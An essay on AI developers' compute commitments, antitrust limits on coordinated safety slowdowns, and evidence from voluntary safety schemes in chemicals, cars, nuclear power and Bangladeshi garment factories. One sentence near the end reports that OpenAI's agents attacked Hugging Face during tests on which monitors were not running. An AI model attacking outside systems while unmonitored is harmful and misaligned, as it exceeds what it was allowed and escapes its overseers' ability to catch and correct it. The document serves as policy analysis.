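Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It owes $70.7 billion of that in the 12 months after September 2026. Reuters found that about 80% of an earlier, smaller total was non-cancellable or payable even if Anthropic did not use the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

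These fixed payments reduce how much revenue a company can afford to lose, although they don't add to the cost of a delay. If a developer with no debts pauses for three months, it has a bad quarter, while one with large debts may default. Anthropic told investors that growth below its expectations could strain its cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

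A company close to default also has a reason to gamble, as the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Suppose a developer owes $10 billion this year. If it keeps a safeguard, it will take in $9 billion and go bankrupt, leaving its shareholders with nothing. If it skips the safeguard, it has a 75% chance of taking in $11 billion and a 25% chance of an accident that leaves it with no income. Skipping the safeguard reduces its average income to $8.25 billion, but gives shareholders a 75% chance of keeping $1 billion. The lenders bear most of the extra risk, along with anyone the accident hurts.

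Anthropic is nowhere near this point. thezvi calculates that it had about $131 billion on hand when it filed for its share offering, enough to cover nearly two years of payments at the coming year's rate with no income. It could easily afford to delay a model by a month. But its bills will rise. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, more than twice its annual revenue at the pace of the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing to pay for what it has ordered.

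That makes long delays much harder than short ones. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that lack similar limits. Yeni Şafak, citing Epoch AI's research, reports that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. After a six-month pause, a developer might be charging for something customers could get elsewhere for very little.

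Some deals are more flexible. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, SpaceX's prospectus described an agreement under which Anthropic paid $1.25 billion a month and either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. A developer that expected to need a long pause could ask for terms like these, or for a right to defer rent while it dealt with a serious safety problem, but it would probably have to pay more for them.

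### What guarantees do to lenders

Lenders usually watch a risky borrower closely because they lose money if it fails, but a guarantee weakens that incentive. According to capefearadvisors, one company bought Google's chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic, and the chip designer Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of that debt. Those lenders have less reason to watch how Anthropic behaves, since Broadcom will repay most of the debt if the borrower can't.

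Nvidia has taken on risk by guaranteeing OpenAI's lease on the Ohio campus, so it would be expected to monitor OpenAI. It could lose a great deal if an AI disaster ruined OpenAI, which gives it a reason to ask about OpenAI's testing. But the campus should eventually hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips, according to press reports that Deutscher relays, so Nvidia profits from growth that a long pause would interrupt. It also has to pay if OpenAI walks away from the lease for any reason, including excessive caution. Nvidia would therefore want OpenAI to avoid a catastrophe but might not welcome a year's delay to prevent an unlikely one.

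OpenAI announced a 20-year lease in Ohio on 17 August 2026 and a two-week training pause the next day, so the lease did not stop it from pausing. But the lease put little pressure on OpenAI to keep training, because it pays nothing until the first buildings are ready in 2028. A harder test will come when a developer discovers a serious problem while it is paying for several gigawatts and its sales are falling.

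### Why long commitments might encourage caution

A company with leases that run to 2045 has a lot to lose if the public turns against AI. Anthropic told investors that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Local opposition can do damage too. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says a delayed site would force Anthropic to limit usage, put off new customers or buy scarcer computing elsewhere.

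This incentive could be strong at the gigawatt site. If a disaster led the government to close the site for a year, the developer would lose about $13.3 billion. Skipping a safeguard to save $275 million would therefore lose money on average if it raised the chance of such a closure by more than about two percentage points. A startup that rented its chips by the hour would have less to lose, because it could stop renting them.

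This is a good reason to expect some caution from the largest developers, but the collective action problem weakens it. A company that skips a safeguard keeps all the savings, while the backlash hits every developer. A company worried about strict laws can also lobby against them instead of spending the money on preventing accidents. The companies with the longest-lived assets are often landlords such as SB Energy, which don't control the models. Long financial commitments probably encourage developers to take precautions that cost little compared with the site, but discourage them from stopping for long.

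### The law against agreeing to slow down

The two developers in the game could each earn 6 if they agreed to keep the safeguard, but that agreement might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a bare agreement between rivals to restrict output, whatever its purpose. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement. Developers would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable.

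AI companies that agree with rivals to be careful may violate antitrust law even if their motive is safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Antitrust penalties are also much larger than those for breaking a safety framework. The government can fine a company up to $100 million for a criminal violation, a hundred times SB 53's maximum, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for obvious cartels, but a company's lawyers would still have more reason to worry about a safety agreement with rivals than about the company's own carelessness.

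Amodei raised the problem himself on 12 September 2026, when he called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that each company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic could admit evaluators on its own, but he wrote that for companies to agree on limits, the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

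Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies named in that headline on behalf of paying customers nationwide. They say the companies' leaders agreed on a slowdown when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. Huamani (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but do object to companies substituting "collective restraint" for "individual accountability".

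The plaintiffs will have to prove there was an agreement, and public support for an idea may not be enough. But they also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If those employees are right, a win for the plaintiffs would leave companies free to slow down only on their own, which competition makes hardest.

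*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new rivals. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, the Justice Department's former antitrust chief, who says genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

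Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The Justice Department can already tell companies whether it would challenge a proposed collaboration. But the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, points out that the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of the Biden administration and did not replace them.

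Antitrust guidance could settle the easier cases. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial joint testing. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and the agencies could say the same about methods for testing AI models. But the 2014 policy doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on when to release a model or how fast to improve it, and developers would need such agreements to escape the race.

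One of the Chamber's experts thought the best policy was to regulate AI in advance. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI could improve itself. If Congress set such limits, companies could slow down by obeying the law, without needing a deal with one another.

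## What safety pledges without sanctions achieved in other industries

Chemical companies and carmakers have also made joint promises with no penalty for breaking them, and researchers have had years to measure the results. Three cases have unusually good data: an American chemical industry programme that began in 1989, a European agreement on carbon dioxide from cars, and an American pledge to fit cars with automatic brakes, which was the only clear success of the three.

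### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In 1984 a toxic gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt every chemical company's reputation, because the public did not distinguish between them. The share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

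The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as emergency planning and worker safety. They specified procedures but not results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so by 2000, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

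*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, worked. King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions that factories have to report. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

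Members improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have done more to improve non-members than members, by drawing critics' attention to non-members.

The gap between the two groups was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Most members had joined at the start, so that test depended on the few companies that joined late or left early. The result is not evidence that joining helped, but it is a reason to be cautious about saying that joining did harm.

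### Why bad performers join

King and Lenox also found that companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. This is adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the least desirable members. A company with a poor record gains the most from a membership that makes it look like everyone else, and a pledge with no entry test doesn't exclude it. After an accident, it can point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Large companies and well-known ones also joined more often, probably because they had more reputation to protect.

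Companies could also free ride on Responsible Care, either by joining and adopting the codes only on paper or by never joining. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after the industry set up Responsible Care, one company's accident did less harm to the others. The programme therefore seems to have protected the industry's reputation while its members cleaned up no faster than before.

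A pledge is also hard to evaluate because companies choose whether to join. If the companies that join are the ones that find it hard to cut pollution, members will do badly even if the pledge helps them. A pledge that does nothing can also look effective because its members were going to cut pollution anyway.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to avoid this problem using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure makes Dow clean up a plant in New Jersey, meeting the programme's codes then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join and bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too.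 The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to change anything in Louisiana, so changes there are better evidence of the programme's own effect.

On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of progress. The estimate would be biased if, for example, Dow used what it had learned at a plant in New Jersey to cut pollution at one in Louisiana. But that bias would make the programme look better than it was, so it can't explain the increase.

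The same two economists reached a very different conclusion about accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method also showed a reduction, but less than a quarter as large. One likely reason accidents differed from pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas the neighbours breathe most of the pollution, so companies had their own reasons to follow advice on preventing explosions. By the same logic, an AI pledge might do more to stop thieves from stealing a developer's models than to stop customers from using those models to harm other people.

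### What outside auditors added

In 2002 the association announced that every member would need certification from independent auditors, starting in 2005. Laws already covered 75% of the programme's original activities by then, up from 13% in 1988, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's 2013 draft paper on certification. Non-members therefore also had to do much of what members had first done voluntarily.

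The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting problems, but not how much it emitted. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared how emissions changed at members' and non-members' plants once certification began. It covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, especially the second, because accidents are rare.

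These results are discouraging for the White House Accord, whose auditors will also check whether a company's controls work as the company intends. But audits of management systems don't always fail. Vidovic and colleagues report that two of the more careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, found that certified facilities cut pollution more than uncertified ones. The chemical industry modelled its certification on this standard. The results may differ because companies choose to seek ISO certification, while Responsible Care required every member to get certified.

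### The European carmakers' 140 grams

Unlike Responsible Care, the European carmakers' agreement set a numerical target and a deadline. In 1998 their association, ACEA, promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, a quarter less than the 1995 average of 186 grams. The promise followed "an aggressive lobbying campaign against legislation", according to *European Parliament and Member States Reach Agreement on Cars and CO2* (2008), a statement by the campaign group Transport and Environment. The Japanese and Korean associations promised to reach the same level by 2009.

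The figures below come from the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010).

| Average emissions of new cars sold in the EU (grams per kilometre) | 2000 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European association | 170.4 | 161.8 | 160.8 | 158.1 | 153.3 |
| Japanese association | 180.9 | 170.9 | 162.5 | 160.5 | 154.8 |
| Korean association | 185.5 | 168.7 | 165.4 | 161.3 | 150.8 |

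The European companies made about 70% of the cut they had promised, missing their target by 13 grams. They needed to cut about 3.5 grams a year, but cut only 1 gram in total between 2004 and 2006. Their average car became 34 kilograms heavier over the eight years in the table.

It isn't clear that the pledge caused even the cuts carmakers did make. They made their largest cuts in 2008, when record oil prices, new taxes on high-emission cars and an approaching binding law led them to bring out more efficient models, according to Transport and Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009). The Commission thought the start of the recession might also explain some of that year's fall.

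The agreement also invited free riding, because the members of each association had to reach the target collectively, as DieselNet's *EU: Cars: Greenhouse Gas Emissions* explains. A company that sold a tenth of the association's cars could cut its own average by 10 grams and lower the joint figure by only 1. It would bear the whole cost, and the association might still miss the target. If it did, nobody could say which company had broken the promise. Progress was very uneven in 2008, when BMW cut its average by 10% but nine of the fourteen large producers in one ranking managed 4% or less, according to Zemo's *European new car CO2 emissions fell 3.3% in 2008* (2009).

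By 2006 the carmakers were clearly going to fail, which persuaded the EU to legislate. A 2009 regulation set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and a target of 95 grams for 2020. Each manufacturer had its own target and had to pay up to €95 per car for every gram above it. A company that sold a million cars at 10 grams over its target could owe hundreds of millions of euros. Transport and Environment complained that the law merely postponed the 2008 goal.

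New cars averaged less than 130 grams by 2013, two years early. The real improvement was smaller, since official laboratory tests increasingly understated what cars emitted on the road. Still, the industry cut emissions faster under the law than it had for most of the voluntary period. The pledge's main effect may have been to delay that law by ten years.

### The automatic braking pledge

In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit automatic emergency braking to new cars they made for the American market. The system applies the brakes when a driver fails to react to an obstacle. Each company promised to equip at least 95% of its cars and light trucks by the production year that ended in August 2023. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, brokered the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

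The companies reported their percentages, and the two brokers published progress updates that named individual carmakers. Four companies had reached 95% by 2019. Ten had reached it by 2020, when five others were still below half, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reports that all 20 had reached 95% by the deadline.

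Some carmakers would surely have fitted the brakes anyway. The technology was already on sale, and the companies that finished several years early can't have needed much persuading. Carmakers also "covet five-star safety ratings", according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*, and IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports reward good braking systems in their own ratings.

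The slower companies are better evidence that the pledge mattered. Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Chrysler cars, went from fitting autobrake on 43% of its vehicles in 2021 to more than 95% a year later, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). In the final year before the deadline, General Motors went from 73% to 98%, Porsche from 70% to 96%, Maserati from 71% to 96% and Jaguar Land Rover from 75% to 99%. Four companies would be unlikely to make such jumps in that same year if they were only following the market.

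IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. That estimate is based on the institute's finding that these systems halve rear-end crashes, but it also depends on how many cars would have had them without the pledge. IIHS helped broker the deal, so it has an interest in a high figure.

The promise was also fairly easy to keep. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by 5 in both, so a qualifying system could still hit the car in front. The carmakers had until the production year beginning in September 2025 to include their heavier vehicles, which counted only as part of a company-wide average. General Motors already met that target in 2023, although it had fitted the brakes to just 6% of its heavier vehicles.

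### The stricter federal rule

Congress ordered a binding braking standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued one in 2024. Cars must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The rule covers every new car and light truck, including heavier models. NHTSA expected it to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

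No carmaker has had to comply yet. The rule gave most of them until September 2029, but their trade association sued in January 2025 to overturn it, and the court has kept the case on hold since that February. On 24 November 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, it said that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected" and that 2025 models had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. The public has 60 days to comment, so the 2029 deadline stands for now.

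Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking and that the rule gave carmakers more than five years to comply. The group finds it odd that the same government department is speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking.

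Supporters of voluntary action can fairly cite this case, because the pledge put a modest system into almost every new car within about seven years, while the law may take until 2031 to require a better one. But in January 2017 NHTSA rejected a petition from consumer advocates for a braking mandate, partly because the carmakers had already promised to fit the systems.

### Are these cases typical?

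Three cases may not be representative, but broader reviews of voluntary environmental schemes are not much more encouraging. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003) found that most schemes met their targets, but only a few improved the environment significantly more than would have happened anyway. *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Darnall and Sides, 2008) pooled earlier studies covering more than 30,000 firms and found that participants did no better overall than non-participants.

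By that standard, the European carmakers were unusual in missing their target outright. Companies more often meet a target that requires little more than they were already going to do. But the reviews mainly cover pollution, so they provide less evidence about product safety pledges such as the one on braking.

Individual studies disagree more than these averages suggest. Vidovic and colleagues list six that found no benefit or even harm and five that found reductions in pollution. Many of them concern the 33/50 Program, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995. Innes and Sam (2008) report in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* that one early study found the program had cut pollution significantly, but a later one argued that the effect disappeared after allowing for changes over time. Participants' emissions fell,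 but emissions were falling anyway, and economists still disagree about how much of the fall to credit to the program.

### What was different about the brakes

Under the braking pledge, each company committed to its own target, with a fixed deadline and results that anyone could count, so a journalist could report that Porsche was at 70% when Volvo was at 100%. By contrast, Responsible Care's members chose their own goals and graded themselves, and no single European carmaker was responsible for meeting the 140-gram target.

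Companies also benefited from keeping the braking pledge, because automatic brakes make a car safer for its buyer and good ratings help to sell it. The buyer of a cleaner car saves on fuel, but nearly all the climate benefit goes to other people. Carmakers could keep the braking pledge by adding a part to their cars, whereas keeping the European one could have required them to sell fewer of the large, powerful cars that many customers wanted.

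The threat of regulation explains the difference less well, because the European carmakers faced it too. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives Andrew King's later view that effective programmes rely on such a threat or on pressure from campaigners, and also need impartial checks on whether members comply. Europe had the checks, but the threatened regulation was years away and would have covered the whole industry, so a carmaker that did its share had no protection if the others failed.

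AI companies' promise to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 resembles the braking pledge because it has a deadline and a separate duty for each company. Their safety frameworks are closer to Responsible Care, since each company sets its own thresholds. A promise to hold back a dangerous model resembles the European agreement, because keeping the promise could mean giving up a product that customers want.

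Developers could copy more of the braking pledge. For example, each could promise that its monitors would cover at least 95% of its test runs by a certain date, and an outside body could publish every company's figure. This would address a failure at OpenAI, whose monitors were not running on the tests from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. The reward would be harder to copy, because no safety rating of AI companies yet seems to affect their sales the way crash ratings affect car sales.

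## When has an industry bound itself without a statute?

Carmakers kept the braking pledge partly because safer cars sell. A promise to hold back a profitable AI model needs stronger backing. Two industries have built private schemes with real power over companies. American utilities founded one after a nuclear accident in 1979, and clothing brands signed on to another after a factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013. Because the utilities already answered to a federal regulator that could close their plants, the clothing brands are the better test of what companies can do without one.

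### How utilities inspect one another

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict regulation and also told the industry to police its own standards. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. INPO has 22 members, a budget of about $110 million and about 375 staff, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which includes a chapter that INPO wrote.

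The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies and described its inspections. About 20 people visited each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. They spent two weeks on site, watched operators handle simulated emergencies and judged the plant against standards stricter than the law. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

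INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. The public never saw the grades. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only if its reports stay private, although it makes sure the NRC hears about any breach of federal rules.

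The grades also affect a utility's insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the industry, covers damage to the plants and charges less for sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and none had ever tried. Federal rules also require reactor owners to carry this kind of insurance, so a utility that lost it would have trouble with its licence as well as its finances.

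INPO's reputation for toughness dates from a confrontation with Philadelphia Electric. Starting in December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the company's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and letters, but the company did too little, and in 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's pressure had failed for more than two years while the plant was running, but it succeeded once the company needed the NRC's permission to restart.

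### Did INPO make reactors safer?

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on more than a hundred interviews, is the classic account of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Officials told him that before the Three Mile Island accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". They learned from the accident that one badly run plant could ruin them all, hence the book's title. Rees also credits a shared professional morality: managers came to treat safe operation as part of their job rather than as a set of rules to satisfy.

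Reactors have become more reliable. In 1980 a typical American plant could deliver about 63% of its maximum output, and by the end of 2024 it could deliver more than 93%. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year to a median of zero by 2000, and workers' radiation doses are near their record low.

It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemical plants. The NRC tightened its rules in the same years, and companies that ran their reactors well bought plants from companies that didn't. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's own lobby group, NEI, credits the utilities, INPO and a strong independent regulator.

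Utilities also had a financial reason to operate safely. An INPO executive told Camacho (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A utility that followed INPO's advice could therefore expect to sell more electricity, but an AI developer usually expects to lose sales by delaying a model.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

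In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-tenths of an inch thick was holding in the reactor's pressure, which it was not designed to do. Edwin Hackett, who helped lead the NRC's review, estimated at a 2003 hearing that the lining might have lasted between a few months and a year. He also said the lid had probably been in a bad state for four to six years, according to the hearing transcript published by the Department of Energy.

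INPO's system should have been good at preventing this, because other plants had already suffered acid corrosion and INPO exists to spread such lessons. Hackett said INPO had the relevant information. After the discovery, INPO warned utilities in a confidential report that the root cause, putting production ahead of safety, might be a wider problem in the industry. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) reports that the public learned of the warning only because somebody leaked it to the New York Times.

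The regulator did no better. The NRC had considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer and therefore inspected it less. GAO's *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004) found that the NRC also let the company postpone a shutdown to look for cracks. Davis-Besse therefore counts against public inspection as much as private. But the two bodies had very different powers to respond. The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, and the reactor stayed shut for two years.

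The NRC plans to inspect plants less. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. Yet several reactor startups are hesitating to join INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. The newcomers haven't seen what INPO did for older plants and may regard it as more red tape. If the NRC relies on INPO and new companies don't join, some reactors could end up with less inspection from both.

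### The contract after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors from an earlier voluntary scheme had visited at least two of the building's factories but had not checked whether the building was structurally sound.

Within weeks, brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. By July, 70 retailers had signed, including H&M and Zara's owner, Inditex, according to Claims Journal (2013), and the total later passed 200. The Accord was a five-year contract with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, so someone other than the brands could enforce it.

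The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety In Bangladesh* required each brand to disclose which factories it used and to make its suppliers accept inspections and carry out repairs. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *The Accord on Safety*, independent engineers inspected the factories for fire, electrical and structural dangers, and the Accord published their reports and the repair plans. Many owners couldn't easily afford the repairs, so brands had to ensure enough money was available and keep buying from the factories, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*.

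The contract required every signatory to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs. If a brand failed to meet its own duties, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the result.

The unions used this power in 2016, when they brought two cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague against brands that they said had not made suppliers fix hazards quickly enough. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories. The brands' names stayed secret under the settlements, and the arbitrators never ruled on whether either brand had broken the agreement. Still, the $2.3 million was more than twice the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53, and the unions obtained it without a regulator's help.

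### The rival Alliance

Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American retailers refused to join the Accord, objecting to the legal liability. They set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Its members owed duties to one another, but unions had no right to enforce them. The figures below are approximate and come from the schemes' own reporting.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
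| Companies | Over 200 | Fewer than 30 |
| Factories covered | About 1,600 | About 700 |
| Hazards corrected by late 2018 | About 90% | 93% |
| Factories cut off by late 2018 | Over 100 | 178 |
| Who could enforce the brands' duties | Unions, through arbitration and courts | Other members |

The similar scores are only rough evidence that the weaker contract did just as well, because the two schemes began with different factories, and a factory that a scheme cut off no longer counted against its score. Several hundred factories also supplied members of both, so the Alliance benefited from repairs that the Accord had demanded. In *Dangerous Delays on Worker Safety* (2016), four labour rights groups examined 175 factories that the Alliance called "on track" and found that most still lacked safe fire exits. The groups supported the Accord, so they weren't neutral, but they relied on the Accord's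 published inspection reports, which anyone could check.

The similar totals suggest that much of the pressure on factories came from the power to stop buying from them, which the schemes shared. The unions' right to sue addressed the separate risk that the brands would lose interest once the news coverage faded.

The best controlled study, *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024), concerns the Alliance. Boudreau worked with Alliance members to enforce a Bangladeshi law on safety committees at a randomly chosen subset of 84 factories. Compliance rose and the committees became more effective. Indicators of physical safety also improved, without a significant loss of efficiency, mostly at factories that already had good managers. This is strong evidence that buyers can make suppliers obey a rule. But the trial tested only the safety committee programme, not the building repairs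 that took up most of the effort of both the Accord and the Alliance, and nobody ran a similar experiment on the Accord's contract.

The Accord's inspections also left out some dangers. Its engineers had not been inspecting boilers when one exploded in 2017 at Multifabs, a factory the Accord covered, and killed 13 people.

Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government came to resent foreign inspectors, and in 2020 a local council of owners, brands and unions took over the inspections. The council did not take over the unions' right to pursue brands in their home courts, according to Eastern Eye's *Retailers, unions extend worker safety accord in Bangladesh*, so the brands and unions preserved that right in a separate agreement. That agreement's successor, the International Accord, now has 300 brands and covers more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan. Brands can still leave when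 a term ends. Hugo Boss and LPP have said they won't sign the renewed agreement for Pakistan, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord*.

### Would the same conditions hold in AI?

INPO depends on the fact that an accident at one utility hurts the others, which is also true of AI developers to some extent. But most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, and their regulators let them pass reasonable costs on to customers, so a utility lost nothing by teaching another how to maintain its pumps. AI developers compete for the same customers, so an accident at one company may also help its rivals win business.

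Congress also strengthened the utilities' shared fate. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every operator may have to pay up to about $166 million per reactor to help compensate the victims of a major accident at any one reactor. Reddy argues that this gave each operator a stake in the others' safety. AI developers could do the same by contract. If the six signatories of the White House Accord each agreed to pay $1 billion whenever one of their models caused serious harm, each would have a good reason to ask how the other five tested their models.

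The utilities' chief executives could meet in one room and judge one another because there were few of them. Frontier developers are also few enough to do this, though developers of open models and most Chinese companies would be left out. Bangladesh shows that a scheme can work with hundreds of members if it has a firm contract and an independent enforcer. A small membership probably matters most where embarrassment is the only sanction.

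A voluntary agreement binds companies only if they would lose something by leaving. A utility that left INPO would risk losing its insurance, and a brand that ignored its duties could face arbitration. An AI company that abandoned the White House Accord would get some bad press. It could give itself more to lose by signing a fixed-term contract with someone entitled to sue.

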